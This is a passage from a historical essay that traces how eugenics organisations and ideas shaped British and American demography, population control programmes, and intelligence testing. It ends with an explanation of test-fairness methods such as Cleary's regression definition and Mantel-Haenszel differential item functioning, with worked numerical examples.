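The British society changed in more visible ways. It became a charity in 1963, which required it to give up propaganda. From 1964 it held annual symposia on how biological and social factors interact. In 1968 it closed the *Eugenics Review* and started a journal for research that combined biology and social science. The Eugenics Society Bulletin's *Review of Eugenics and Politics in Britain 1900-1914* (1977) described the founders' "exuberant optimism" as belonging to a grandfather's generation.

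Giving up propaganda is weak evidence on its own, because a society practising crypto-eugenics would have been willing to do the same. How the society used its money is better evidence. It could influence who had children through its grants to family planning bodies and through the birth control clinic that Stopes left it when she died in 1958.

Tim Black, a doctor, bought the clinic in the mid-1970s and founded Marie Stopes International with his wife and a business partner. Sutherland presents the sale as a case study in successful crypto-eugenics, but the essay also quotes Black's own explanation of his motives. In New Guinea he had saved the life of a baby whose widowed mother already had five children and no steady income, and he learned that she had wanted the baby to die. He concluded that preventing a birth could matter as much as saving a life. Many people reject that conclusion,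 but Black based it on one woman's poverty, not on heredity. Sutherland offers no evidence that the new owners shared the society's aims.

The British record therefore supports both readings, at different dates. In 1960 the society certainly intended to pursue eugenics covertly. By the time it became the Galton Institute, it had sold the clinic and spent a quarter of a century running symposia, and the case that it still had hidden aims rests mostly on suspicion. Historians can test that suspicion at the Wellcome Collection, which holds the society's annual reports up to 2008 and later deposits of minutes and files on bequests. Osborn's letters revealed his hidden aims, and the British papers might show whether the Galton Institute's officers had any.

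### From Galton to Adelphi

"Galton Institute" was an odd name for an organisation leaving eugenics behind, since Galton had invented the word. It closely resembled the name the council had considered in 1960, when it wanted to sound less evocative. Members no longer had to explain "eugenics" to strangers, but anyone who knew the history would still recognise the tribute to Galton.

The Galton Institute kept its name until December 2021, by which time University College London had already taken Galton's name off a lecture theatre. In The Biologist's *Adelphi Genetics Forum* (2023), the organisation explained that as more people learned of Galton's racism and his part in eugenics, his name had become "toxic" and was hampering its work. That is a practical reason, much like Kirk's in 1972. The organisation said it had long since given up any support for eugenic ideas, so it was changing its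 name but not its direction.

The Forum was unusually frank about why it had not closed down and started again. A new body could not have taken over its charitable status, its 500 members or its assets. The Forum also thought that continuing was "more honest", because it could take responsibility for its past and openly reject the old ideas. This second reason conveniently suited its practical interests, and the Forum did not say how much of its money came from eugenicists' bequests.

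The Forum did start to address the history. *Living with the Eugenic Past* (Arney, 2022) introduces a series of interviews from its 2022 conference on what justice requires for the victims of eugenics and how universities should deal with their part in it. The speakers included Elaine Riddick, a survivor who campaigns on the subject. Osborn's society had also criticised earlier eugenicists, but it did so to save eugenics.

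The Forum's grants also suggest that it has moved away from trying to improve the population. Its first doctoral studentship went to a project at University College London called "Removing the population concept from evolutionary genetics". It also runs a conference for schoolteachers and thinks biology students should learn about eugenics as part of their degrees. These activities give it no influence over who has children. Other scientists seem satisfied. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *RSB welcomes Adelphi Genetics Forum as new MO* (2023), the society admitted the Forum as a full member that February.

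Probably nothing the Forum did would satisfy Sutherland. He wrote before the 2021 change, when University College London was considering whether to rename its buildings, and argued that scientists were disowning Galton to save his idea. His main example was the geneticist Adam Rutherford, who condemned embryo selection for intelligence as scientifically illiterate but accepted it for serious diseases. Sutherland asked whether selecting for intelligence would be acceptable if the science worked, and complained that Rutherford had not answered. That is a good question for anyone who objects to eugenics only because it would not work. But Sutherland counts any selection against a genetic disease as eugenics, a definition that would include most of modern medical genetics.

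The Forum calls eugenic and racist ideas both "morally unacceptable and scientifically flawed". It blames eugenics for creating false hierarchies between people of different class, ethnicity and culture. It does not mention disability there, although the society's longest campaign in Britain was to sterilise people it called mentally defective.

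## Demography, from eugenics to population control to reproductive rights

The eugenics societies lost members after the Second World War, but demography, the academic field they had helped to build, grew quickly. In the 1940s demographers stopped discussing the "quality" of populations and became experts on their size and growth, which American foundations and then the US government wanted to control. The field soon moved from eugenics to population control, which was later discredited too, and several of the same people and funders were involved in both.

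### A scientific association without Margaret Sanger

Campaigners and donors organised population research before scientists did. In *Science or Advocacy?*, the demographer McDonald finds three motives among the American philanthropists who supported it in the 1920s. Some thought that economies could develop only if people had fewer children. Eugenicists worried that the wrong people were having the most children. Feminists wanted every woman to have access to contraception. Feminism was the most controversial of these causes, and eugenics was the least controversial because it was then regarded as accepted science.

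Margaret Sanger, the American birth control campaigner, raised the money for a World Population Conference in Geneva in 1927 and called for a permanent international association to follow it. Scientists founded one in Paris the next year and left her out. Its statutes confined it to "scientific investigation in the strict sense" and barred it from supporting any population policy, whether for more births or fewer. McDonald thinks the rule was a compromise between rival causes, since Sanger complained that some French and Italian members wanted higher birth rates.

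Sanger tried again at home, with the support of the Milbank Memorial Fund, a public health charity in New York. Henry Pratt Fairchild held a planning meeting in his office at New York University in December 1930. Thirty-eight people, including Sanger, met the following May to organise the Population Association of America. According to the association's *Our History*, Frederick Osborn suggested that she should not become an officer, because the association wanted "a scientific focus" and not an activist one.

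Anyone interested in population could join the Population Association of America. Campaigners might easily have outnumbered the scientists, so the founders put an inner group of scientists, the College of Fellows, in charge. The College lasted until 1954, when the demographer Irene Taeuber was the association's president. She later described the College as "a gentlemen's club".

The founders kept Sanger from office because she was an activist, but few of them seem to have thought of eugenics as activism. Osborn soon became the leading reformer of the American Eugenics Society. The historian Merchant, in *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World*, lists him and another eugenicist, Frank Lorimer, among the association's early members. She also reports that by the mid-1930s most American demographers wanted legal birth control as a means to eugenics, although they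 had dropped the prejudice against some European nationalities that lay behind the immigration limits of the 1920s.

### Biologists and statisticians

The early members also disagreed about how to study population. Merchant (2022), in *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*, describes two camps. The biologists Raymond Pearl and Edward East treated a nation as a kind of organism that grows until food runs short. Louis Dublin and Alfred Lotka, statisticians at the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, worked from the birth and death rates at each age. Their method can reveal a coming decline while births still far outnumber deaths. This can happen when a country has many young adults but each couple is having too few children to replace itself, so the population will fall once that generation grows old.

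Biologists and statisticians both saw that American population growth was slowing. The biologists Pearl and East concluded that the country was nearly full, so they argued for limits on immigration. The statisticians Dublin and Lotka, both born in Europe, thought the country would soon have too few people and argued against the limits. In the 1930s the population grew more slowly than the biologists had predicted, although food was plentiful, and Pearl gave up his earlier theories. Funders preferred the younger social scientists who had taken up the statisticians' methods, and these social scientists began to call themselves demographers.

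Demographers therefore had some reason to blame biologists for the field's eugenic past, as they did after the war. But the Milbank fund, their main private sponsor from 1928, also had eugenic aims. It hoped to spread birth control among the poor and encourage large families in the white middle class. It paid for the Population Association, the field's first journal and its first graduate programme, at Princeton University's Office of Population Research. At the end of 1941, researchers at Princeton and the Scripps Foundation in Ohio were using Milbank money to study how couples decide how many children to have and how to influence those decisions in a eugenic direction. Most of these researchers were economists and sociologists rather than biologists.

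### Britain's Population Investigation Committee

In Britain the connection was more direct, because the Eugenics Society itself set up the main research body, the Population Investigation Committee, in 1936. The Society's members worried that the birth rate was falling fastest among better-off families, and they needed better statistics to study the trend. Sear notes that they could have worked through the existing British Population Society. But that group included George Pitt-Rivers, whom the government interned during the war as a Nazi sympathiser, and Reginald Ruggles Gates, who believed that human races were separate species. The Eugenics Society's officers may have wanted a body whose membership they could control.

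British demographers still use data sources and a journal that eugenicists helped create. The Eugenics Society's lobbying led to a 1938 law under which registrars recorded more detail about each birth, such as the mother's age and how many children she already had. The Population Investigation Committee helped start the 1946 national birth cohort study, one of the longest-running in the world. Records like these are useful to researchers whether they support or oppose eugenics. The committee also founded the journal *Population Studies* in 1947 and still publishes it. The journal's first editor, David Glass, belonged to the Eugenics Society.

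The London School of Economics, which housed the committee in its early years, had also given a chair in social biology to Lancelot Hogben, a biologist and strong opponent of eugenics. Eugene Grebenik, the journal's second editor, credited Hogben's short-lived department with making British demography independent of the eugenicists. The British case therefore does not fit the account in which biologists brought eugenics into demography and social scientists removed it.

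### The cost of separation

American demographers moved away from eugenics in several steps. They already had a rule against taking positions. Frank Notestein, the economist who directed the Princeton office, thought it served them well, because studies "that might have been viewed as dangerous proceeded with little difficulty". Next they narrowed the subject. In his introduction to a 1945 volume on world population, the sociologist Kingsley Davis, then at Princeton, wrote that it contained nothing on population "quality", for lack of both space and relevance. In 1947 the international association restarted under a new name, with social scientists in control. Ramsden finds that demographers then described their move from biology to social science as a move from ideology to objectivity.

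Geneticists withdrew from the subject too. In 1947 Theodosius Dobzhansky, the population geneticist who later joined the eugenics society's board, wrote to a colleague that all that was left was "to pull oneself up in a good ivory tower" and come out only when really necessary.

This made demography respectable, but it cut demographers off from research they needed. In 1965 three scientists planning a joint training programme called demographers and geneticists "abysmally ignorant of each other's fields". In the 1960s Britain's Royal Society set up a group of biologists and social scientists to study population, then closed it after eight years, fearing that people would connect it with eugenics. In 1970 a group of geneticists, biologists and demographers, including Glass, argued in *Population Studies* that the social sciences needed genetics. By 2021 their article had four citations on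 Google Scholar.

### The attempt at a genetic demography

Osborn tried to reunite the two sciences in the 1960s, at the Princeton conferences that brought geneticists and demographers into his society. Participants hoped to create a "genetic demography" that would study how marriage patterns and family size change the distribution of genes in a population.

They had a good scientific reason. Natural selection depends on how much people differ in the number of children they have, and demographers measure exactly that. In 1958 the geneticist James Crow proposed an index of the opportunity for selection. In its simplest form, which leaves out early deaths, the index is the variance in the number of children (V) divided by the square of the average number (m):

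I = V / m²

If every couple has exactly two children, V is 0 and selection through births stops. If half the couples have one child and half have three, the average is still 2 but V is 1, so I is 0.25. If half have none and half have four, V is 4 and I is 1. The index gives an upper limit on the rate of genetic change, which a population would reach only if differences in family size were entirely inherited. Using census figures from 1910 to 1950, Crow found that families were becoming more alike in size, so selection was weakening.

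Dobzhansky studied social mobility with fruit flies, selecting them for their response to light and gravity. He kept a small population called "Aristo" and a larger one called "plebs". In every generation he moved the best flies from plebs to Aristo and the worst from Aristo to plebs, at rates that matched measurements of human social mobility. The plebs kept a large share of the able flies, which was evidence against the old eugenic belief that each class had its own set of abilities. But Dobzhansky also concluded that free movement between classes, together with the tendency of like to marry like, would eventually concentrate the genes for special talents in some individuals. This conclusion holds for people only if social success depends on inherited ability as directly as the flies' promotion did, which was disputed.

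Many of the researchers had eugenic interests, which affected the traits they chose to study. Richard Osborne of the University of Wisconsin, for example, planned to measure intelligence, marriage and fertility among "society's most valuable resource". Senior demographers were also still thinking about population quality. In 1970 Notestein complained privately that campaigns for a two-child limit would "almost certainly stimulate the wrong people", because responsible and educated couples were the most likely to comply. Two years later Dudley Kirk, the former demographic director of the Population Council, wrote in print that "potentially superior parents" would give way to less accomplished people.

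The attempt failed in the 1970s, after William Shockley and Arthur Jensen had made any link between genes, intelligence and birth rates highly controversial. Researchers from both fields answered them with the new surveys, pointing out that differences within groups mattered more than differences between groups, but the dispute had already divided scientists along political lines. The geneticist James Neel, who had taken part in some of the joint research, decided that the only workable policy was the same number of children for every couple, because any other policy meant judging who deserved to have children. A federal commission's 1972 report on American population growth covered only medical genetics in its one section on genetics, although Osborn had asked for more.

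### From quality to quantity

Notestein and Davis did not at first see rapid population growth as a problem in itself. During the war they helped develop the theory of the demographic transition. In this theory, better food and sanitation lower the death rate first when a country modernises. The birth rate falls later, once parents no longer depend on large families. The population grows fast in between and then levels off. In 1944 Notestein and Davis argued that colonial rule had trapped poor countries in the middle of this process by bringing enough public health to reduce deaths while holding back the industry that would have reduced births. They recommended independence and development aid.

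Their advice threatened American companies that bought raw materials from these countries, and the men who ran such companies also ran the big foundations. In 1944 the Rockefeller Foundation made its first grant to the Princeton office and immediately became its largest patron. By 1948 Notestein was writing that population growth itself kept poor countries poor. Merchant thinks he was probably responding to the foundation's advisers, who doubted that development would lead to smaller families. The evidence for this is mainly the timing, which is suggestive but not proof. More sympathetically, she also suggests that both men still believed in development but realised that no rich donor would pay for it.

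Dennis Hodgson and other historians had already suggested that demographers adapted their theories to suit population control. Merchant goes further and argues that the idea of global overpopulation came from outside demography. Guy Irving Burch, an anti-immigrant eugenicist who introduced the phrase "population explosion" in 1937, was one of its main promoters. In a 1945 book, he and a co-author took a claim that the earth could provide for everyone alive in 1940, about 2.5 billion people by their count, and treated that number as the maximum. Demographers mostly kept their objections to themselves, and Merchant suspects this was because public alarm brought them grants.

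In 1952 Notestein and the Standard Oil heir John D. Rockefeller 3rd set up the Population Council, which paid for research on contraceptives and how to promote them, and advised foreign governments on family planning. Osborn helped to found it and was its president from 1957 to 1959, when the Council was making regular grants to the American Eugenics Society. Merchant sees the Council as the Milbank fund's eugenic project on a global scale. That fairly describes Osborn's part, since he valued demography as a way to pursue eugenic aims without naming them. It fits the other backers less well, because many of them mainly feared communism and the loss of markets and raw materials.

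The evidence for population control came after the policy. Eugene Black, the president of the World Bank, asked Notestein for a pamphlet explaining that countries could not develop while their populations grew quickly. Notestein answered that he had no evidence for this, so the Bank gave Princeton a grant to produce some. Ansley Coale, a demographer, and Edgar Hoover, an economist at the CIA, published the resulting study of India in 1958. They simulated thirty years of growth under different birth rates, assuming that households with fewer children would save more, that the savings would become investment, and that extra people would not produce enough to raise average income.

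On these assumptions, halving the birth rate left income per head 40% higher after thirty years, or about 1.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. That is a worthwhile gain, but it does not show that India would otherwise stay poor. In 1967 Coale nevertheless described high fertility as "an impediment if not a total barrier" to development. Campaigners advertised the study in newspapers, and the US National Academy of Sciences largely repeated it in a 1963 report that the Population Council paid for. The US foreign aid agency's budget for population control rose from $10 million in 1965 to nearly $125 million in 1972.

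### Surveys that created demand

The Council also had to persuade governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and it did this largely with surveys. By 1970 researchers had carried out about 400 surveys, in at least fifty countries, of what women knew and thought about contraception and whether they used it. Interviewers told women that some couples "do something to keep from getting pregnant too often" and asked whether they approved. Many interviewers were local middle-class women who supported the programmes, and some explained the questions and steered the answers. The Council counted approval, or a wish for no more children, as demand for family planning, and used the totals to urge governments to expand their programmes.

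Merchant estimates that real demand was probably higher than the Council expected and lower than the surveys indicated. Many women did want contraception, so the programmes were not only something foreigners forced on them. But the surveys often accompanied a new plastic intrauterine device that cost pennies and needed a health worker to remove it. One speaker at a Council conference saw this as an advantage, because "once the damn thing is in the patient cannot change her mind".

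Local elites often needed little persuading. The Council gave Mercedes Concepcion, a Filipina biostatistician, a fellowship to study demography in Chicago. She later directed a population institute in Manila and then a government committee whose proposals became the Philippines' Population Act of 1971. In India, Jamaica and Peru, middle-class reformers had their own ideas about which groups should have fewer children, and they aimed birth control at the rural poor, poor Black women and migrants to the cities.

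In 1967 a group of graduate students calling themselves Concerned Demographers challenged the consensus at the Population Association's annual meeting, and their professors denied them resources. McDonald, who met similar pressure while working in Indonesia in the early 1970s, says the consensus was advocacy, whether or not it was correct, because it had no theoretical foundation. The association still had its rule against taking positions, but young demographers who disagreed with its leading members had little reason to consider it neutral. The international union followed its own rule more carefully and never endorsed the American programme.

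### Coercion in India

The Council's leaders opposed compulsion. Davis suggested in 1967 that governments should consider measures such as compulsory sterilisation after a fifth child. In a draft reply to such ideas, Notestein, Kirk and a colleague wrote that anyone who remembered Nazi Europe should distrust a law that gave governments such power. Davis had left population quality out of his 1945 volume because he considered it irrelevant, but by 1965 he supported Hermann Muller's eugenic proposals.

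The Council could not control how governments used its arguments. At the United Nations' World Population Conference in 1974, many poorer countries rejected American-led population control, and India's representative, Karan Singh, said that "development is the best contraceptive". But India then became more coercive at home. Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties from 1975 to 1977, and in the worst year officials sterilised some eight million people, many of them by force or under threat.

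American demographers did not order the sterilisations, and Indian nationalists had made family planning part of nation-building before independence. After 1947, middle-class Indian campaigners began promoting birth control among the poor. But Coale and Hoover had chosen India as their example, and demographers had let officials believe that the evidence was much stronger than it was. Sear sees in both population control and eugenics the assumption that some groups are inherently superior to others, although population controllers seldom mentioned genes. Both movements also let powerful people decide which births were a problem. Demographers kept this way of thinking about the poor after they removed population quality from their subject in the 1940s.

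### Did Cairo change practice?

By the 1990s population control had lost much of its support. Population growth had begun to slow, the mass starvation that campaigners had predicted had not happened, and the abuses were well known. In 1994, at a United Nations conference in Cairo, 179 governments agreed to base family planning instead on people's right to decide freely how many children to have and when. They also agreed that governments should not set quotas of clients for family planning workers to recruit. The agreement on quotas mattered most in practice, because officials with numbers to meet had a reason to pressure people.

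Sear suspects that the change was "more apparent in language than practice". The language is weak evidence of change, because the Population Council had used it long before. In 1966 its communications director, Bernard Berelson, drafted a statement that called family planning a human right, and twelve heads of state signed it. They justified the right by the need to slow population growth and said much less about parents' freedom to choose.

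The 1994 Cairo conference seems to have changed what governments could openly defend more than what happened in their clinics. Japan gave up its eugenic sterilisation policy in 1996, but China kept its one-child policy until 2015. Peru had abandoned population control in the 1970s, but in the late 1990s it sterilised more than 200,000 people, mostly poor and Indigenous women, many of whom had not freely agreed. Sear also cites recent research showing that coercion continues in family planning programmes.

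### Sear's warning and the response

In 2021, Sear argued in *Population Studies* that demographers had rejected eugenics so completely that many stopped noticing it. Her article marked the 75th anniversary of the journal, which the Eugenics Society's committee had founded. About fifteen years earlier, when she and a colleague proposed a master's course in evolutionary social science, a member of staff wrote that it sounded like eugenics. This frustrated her because she assumed eugenics was history. She changed her mind when she found that researchers were using a set of supposed national IQ scores in mainstream journals. Two demographers had recently written that "no self-respecting academic" would claim that inherited mental ability divides the strong from the weak. Sear did not name them because she thought many social scientists made the same mistake.

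Her explanation is that social scientists avoided anything biological while many evolutionary researchers dismissed social science, so neither side criticized poor work. She also argues that demographers seldom discuss their own past, and notes that Grebenik's history of British demography had been cited only 29 times in thirty years. Citation counts are weak evidence of what people know, as she partly admits, but her point about isolation is stronger. The national IQ scores came from small and unrepresentative samples, a flaw demographers are trained to spot. Demographers' silence did not cause the revival of eugenic claims, most of which came from psychologists, but by staying silent they deprived the argument of a well-qualified group of critics.

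Sear wants demographers to teach students about the field's eugenic past, to ask who produces demographic research and why, and to work with geneticists again, which would undo part of the post-war separation. Other contributors to the anniversary issue also wrote about bias and power in demographic research. In the same year, thousands of scientists signed a paper that proposed population control as one answer to climate change. Few of them were demographers, perhaps because demographers knew more than most about the abuses.

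On its public history page, the Population Association of America still says it kept Sanger from office because it wanted to be scientific rather than activist. This was Osborn's reason, but the short, three-paragraph page does not mention that he was a eugenicist.

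## Mental testing and the rise of fairness standards

Demographers could stop studying population "quality", but psychologists had built the tool for measuring it, the intelligence test, and schools, armies and employers wanted to keep using the test. Psychologists kept it and gradually changed the rules for its design and use. The biggest changes came after 1968, under pressure from Black psychologists, workers and schoolchildren's lawyers.

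### What the first testers wanted

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He attributed this to a single general ability, which he called *g*. Researchers still use the statistical methods he invented to estimate it. Spearman also had eugenic hopes for *g*, and in 1912 he and Bernard Hart imagined an official index of every child's intelligence and suggested that the state might one day set a minimum score for voting and for having children. Sear describes this as part of a wider pattern, in which researchers with eugenic interests developed intelligence tests and then tried to show that scores differed between social groups and correlated with family size.

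The French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first usable intelligence test in 1905 to find Paris schoolchildren who needed extra help, and he protested against the "brutal pessimism" of people who thought such tests measured something fixed. The Americans who imported his test quickly assumed that it measured an inborn capacity, according to *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), a federal district court ruling on California's schools.

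Henry Goddard, who helped bring intelligence testing to the United States, worked at an institution for "feeble-minded" children in New Jersey. In 1914 he was the psychologist on a committee that looked for the best way to cut off the "defective germ-plasm" in the American population. The committee recommended segregation and sterilisation, and asked psychologists for tests that would identify the people to sterilise. *Examining Psychology's Contributions to the Belief in Racial Hierarchy* (Faye, Bazar and colleagues, 2021), a history that the American Psychological Association (APA) commissioned, describes this work and reports that 31 APA presidents between 1892 and 1947 held leading positions in eugenics organisations. The APA elects a president each year, so that is more than half of them.

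Lewis Terman of Stanford University, APA president in 1923, published the Stanford-Binet test in 1916. He predicted that tests would soon bring tens of thousands of "high-grade defectives" under society's supervision, and that they would have fewer children as a result. He thought low intelligence was especially common in Mexican and Black families and probably inborn, and he wanted children from these families put in separate classes and trained as "efficient workers". He later joined the Human Betterment Foundation, which promoted sterilisation in California. *APA Apologizes for Role in Racism and Eugenics* (2021), a blog post by a psychology teacher, quotes a letter whose writer was pleased to tell the foundation's head, E. S. Gosney, that its work had influenced the intellectuals behind Hitler's programme. The foundation printed the letter in its newsletter, where Terman could have read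 it.

California adopted Terman's ideas. In 1921 the state first gave special classes a legal basis. That year its superintendent of schools cited a survey Terman had directed and said that teaching feeble-minded children alongside others was "an extravagance". By 1927 the state had 5,322 children in special schools or classes.

### The army tests and Carl Brigham

During the First World War, Robert Yerkes, then APA president, organised the testing of nearly two million army recruits. Terman and Goddard helped write the tests. Many questions depended on familiarity with American life, and the psychologists classed 89% of Black recruits as "morons".

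In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), Carl Brigham, a young psychologist at Princeton, reanalysed the results. He divided European immigrants into Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean "races" and ranked them in that order. *Inventing The SAT* (Owen, 1984) quotes his view that racial mixture was a greater threat to the United States than to any European country.

Brigham's own data supported a simpler explanation, that the tests partly measured knowledge of English and of American customs. Immigrants who had lived in the United States longer scored higher. The anthropologist Herskovits pointed this out at the time in *Brains and the immigrant*, a review for The Nation. Brigham had already answered this objection by arguing that immigration had shifted from northern to southern Europe, so the earlier arrivals came from better stock. Nautilus' *The Creator of the SAT Was an Infamous Eugenicist*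 argues that he brought in the racial analysis to explain away the stronger pattern, the link between scores and years of residence.

According to Facing History & Ourselves' *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores*, the book confirmed what many readers already believed. Eugenicists cited psychological research to Congress before it passed the Immigration Act of 1924, which set national quotas that sharply limited arrivals from southern and eastern Europe. Brigham retracted his conclusions in 1930. The Daily Beast's *The Racist Origins of the SAT* quotes him as writing that the army study "with its entire hypothetical superstructure of racial differences collapses completely". Goddard had conceded in 1928 that most feeble-minded people did not need to live in institutions. Both men deserve some credit, since few eugenicists recanted in print, but Congress kept the quotas until 1965.

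Between his 1923 book and its retraction, Brigham developed the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), which the College Board, an association of colleges, introduced in 1926. Critics often cite the book to present the SAT as a eugenic device. Saretzky (1982) doubts this in *Carl Campbell Brigham, The Native Intelligence Hypothesis, and the Scholastic Aptitude Test*, because elite colleges already used quotas to keep out Jewish and other minority applicants and didn't need a test to do it, and because Brigham had come to doubt that the SAT measured intelligence at all. The paper came from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the SAT and had an interest in the answer, but the argument about quotas is still a good one. The Daily Beast adds that high scores later helped the immigrant groups Brigham had ranked low get into the same colleges.

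### Critics inside psychology

Even after Brigham's retraction, 25% of psychologists in a 1934 survey thought the data showed Black people to be inherently inferior in intelligence, compared with 5% of sociologists and anthropologists.

Faye and colleagues describe several Black and Mexican American psychologists who had better evidence but little influence. George Sanchez criticised the research on Spanish-speaking children in 1932. Albert Beckham tested 1,100 schoolchildren and found that environment greatly affected their scores. Herman Canady showed in 1936 that the race of the examiner could affect a Black child's result. White psychologists often dismissed this work. In 1950 the APA set up a Committee on Test Standards to write technical rules, which critics complained largely ignored race and culture. The APA published its first full *Standards for Educational and Psychological Tests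 and Manuals* in 1966.

In 1968 a group of 75 Black psychologists left the APA and founded the Association of Black Psychologists. They asked for a moratorium on testing because they considered the tests culturally biased and unfair. The APA appointed a committee, which acknowledged problems but decided that the main one was the misuse and misinterpretation of tests, and that the tests themselves were sound enough to keep. The profession has held roughly that position ever since. It is a reasonable account of some abuses, but it fits the history badly, because Terman's plans for the test included separate classes and the control of reproduction from the beginning.

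### Griggs and Larry P.

The courts went further than the committee. Until 1965 Duke Power, an electricity company, employed Black workers at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, only in the Labor Department, where the best job paid less than the worst job in any other department. The Civil Rights Act outlawed this from 2 July 1965. That day the company began to require new recruits to the better departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as finish high school. It later let existing workers without a diploma transfer if they passed the Wonderlic test of general intelligence and a test of mechanical understanding. About half of all high school graduates would have fallen short of the pass marks. Thirteen of the plant's fourteen Black employees sued.

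The Supreme Court ruled for them unanimously in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). According to the opinion, which FindLaw reprints, the justices accepted that the company had not intended to discriminate, but held that good intentions were not enough. If a requirement shuts out Black applicants at a much higher rate, the employer must show that it relates to the job. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Duke Power had never studied whether its tests predicted good work, and white employees hired before the requirements were doing well. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included both of Duke Power's.

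Spearman and Terman had wanted to measure the person in the abstract. After *Griggs*, an American employer could not rely on such a measure just because a psychologist had produced it. But Chief Justice Burger also called tests obviously useful, and employers went on using those they could show were related to the job.

*Larry P. v. Riles* concerned the special classes that California had begun in Terman's day. In 1971 lawyers for Black children in San Francisco challenged the use of IQ tests to put them in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". Across the state, Black children made up 10% of pupils and about 25% of those classes. Judge Robert Peckham ruled in 1979 that the state had placed children using culturally biased tests that nobody had validated for the purpose. He found that the classes were "dead-end" and that children fell further behind in them.

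Peckham's evidence of bias was partly about how publishers had built the tests. David Wechsler, who devised one of the main ones, admitted in 1944 that his norms did not apply to Black Americans, because he had tested only white people to set them. In the 1970s publishers added Black children to the samples they used for setting norms, but Peckham was unimpressed because they had barely changed the questions. One question asked what a child should do if a smaller child of the same sex hit them, and the right answer was not to hit back. Black children aged six and seven gave answers scored as wrong more than twice as often as white children, which Peckham attributed to culture. He wanted more evidence of this kind, but the publishers had never systematically compared how Black and white children did on each question.

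Peckham banned the use of IQ tests to place Black children in these classes unless a court approved it. An appeals court later upheld the ban but rejected his finding that the state had intentionally discriminated. In 1980 John Grady, a federal judge in Chicago, reviewed the same family of tests question by question, decided that only nine questions were biased, and let schools continue to use the tests alongside other evidence. Neither judge had a reliable way to distinguish biased questions from difficult ones.

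### Bias as a mistake in prediction

Psychologists had already begun to define bias statistically. In 1968 T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased against a group if it consistently predicts worse results for its members than they go on to achieve. Suppose a college uses a test score X to predict a student's average grade Y with a straight line:

predicted Y = a + bX

The test is unbiased in Cleary's sense if the same line predicts grades from scores for both groups. If the line predicts a grade of 2.8 for a certain score, but students from one group with that score average 3.0, the test is biased against them. If they average 2.6, it is biased in their favour. Cleary compared Black and white students at three integrated colleges. At two of them she found no significant difference between the groups' lines, and at the third the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they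 earned.

Cleary's definition has the advantage that it can be checked, but it assumes the grades are fair. If professors mark one group down unfairly, a test that predicts those marks perfectly counts as unbiased. The psychologist Robert Thorndike raised another difficulty in 1971. Suppose the same line predicts job performance from test scores in groups A and B, the correlation between score and performance within each group is 0.5, and group A's average score is one standard deviation higher. The gap in average performance is then only half a standard deviation. If an employer hires everyone who scores above group A's average, 50% of group A and 16% of group B are hired, yet 31% of group B would perform better than group A's average worker. An employer can therefore use a test that meets Cleary's standard and still reject a much larger share of the capable people in the lower-scoring group.

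### Comparing matched test takers

Cleary's method applies to a whole test. To check a single question, testing companies look for differential item functioning (DIF), which means that people from different groups who have about equal knowledge and skill do very differently on it. At ETS, analysts match people by their total test score and compare the groups at each score level (Zieky, 2003, *A DIF Primer*). A common technique is the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, which two statisticians published in a cancer research journal in 1959.

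Take one question and two score levels, with 100 people from each group at each level.

| Score level | Group A right | Group A wrong | Group B right | Group B wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 2.67 |
| Higher | 90 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 2.25 |

At the lower level, group A's odds of a right answer are 80 to 20, or 4, and group B's are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of 2.67. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that matched people from the two groups did equally well.

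To pool the levels, multiply group A's right answers by group B's wrong answers at each level, divide by the number of people at that level, and add up the results. Then do the same with group A's wrong answers and group B's right answers, and divide the first total by the second:

(80 × 40/200 + 90 × 20/200) ÷ (20 × 60/200 + 10 × 80/200) = (16 + 9) ÷ (6 + 4) = 2.5

ETS converts this to its own difficulty scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives about −2.15. The minus sign means the question is harder for group B, normally the minority group or women.

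ETS sorts questions into three categories. Category A holds questions whose value is under 1.0 in either direction or could easily be due to chance. Category C holds questions whose value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0, and category B holds the rest. With 400 people, the standard error here is about 0.6, so the question just qualifies for category C on a one-sided test at the 5% level. Test writers may use a category C question only if the test plan requires it, they justify the choice in writing, and a second reviewer agrees. If the problem appears only after people have taken the test, reviewers who did not work on the test decide whether to drop the question before anyone gets a score.

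### What the procedure cannot detect

A high value does not prove that a question is unfair, so someone has to judge what the question is for. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than matched men do. It is fair in a licensing exam for nurses, who all need to know the answer, but possibly unfair in a test of general knowledge.

A low value does not prove that a question is fair, either. Suppose the figures for the lower level stay the same, but at the higher level group B has 80 right and 20 wrong and group A has 60 right and 40 wrong. The question then favours group A among weaker candidates and group B among stronger ones. The two totals are both 22, so the pooled odds ratio is 1 and the question looks fair. Analysts can catch this by checking each level separately or by using another method such as logistic regression.

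Bias that runs through the whole test is much harder to catch. If every question is harder for group B because of something irrelevant, such as unfamiliar vocabulary, then group B's total scores fall too. Analysts then match members of group B with less able members of group A, and no single question stands out. Zieky acknowledges that using a possibly biased score to search for biased questions looks circular. ETS removes the suspicious questions from the total and matches people again, which helps if a few questions are bad but not if most of them are. Otherwise, it relies on separate evidence that the scores are valid. In the tutorial *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for a biased question, though it is necessary only when the total score is a fair basis for matching.

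The procedure ignores the overall gap between groups by design. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call that gap "impact" and insist on comparing only comparable people. In the worked example, 85% of group A and 70% of group B answered correctly, a gap of 15 points. On another question, 60% of people at the lower level and 90% at the higher level might answer correctly, whichever group they belong to. If three-quarters of group A is at the higher level and three-quarters of group B is at the lower, 82.5% of group A and 67.5% of group B will answer correctly. The gap is again 15 points, but the odds ratio is 1. Under this method, the gap counts as a real difference in knowledge. That may be correct, but the difference may exist because group B went to worse schools, as the Black workers in *Griggs* had.

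### Did better rules answer the charge?

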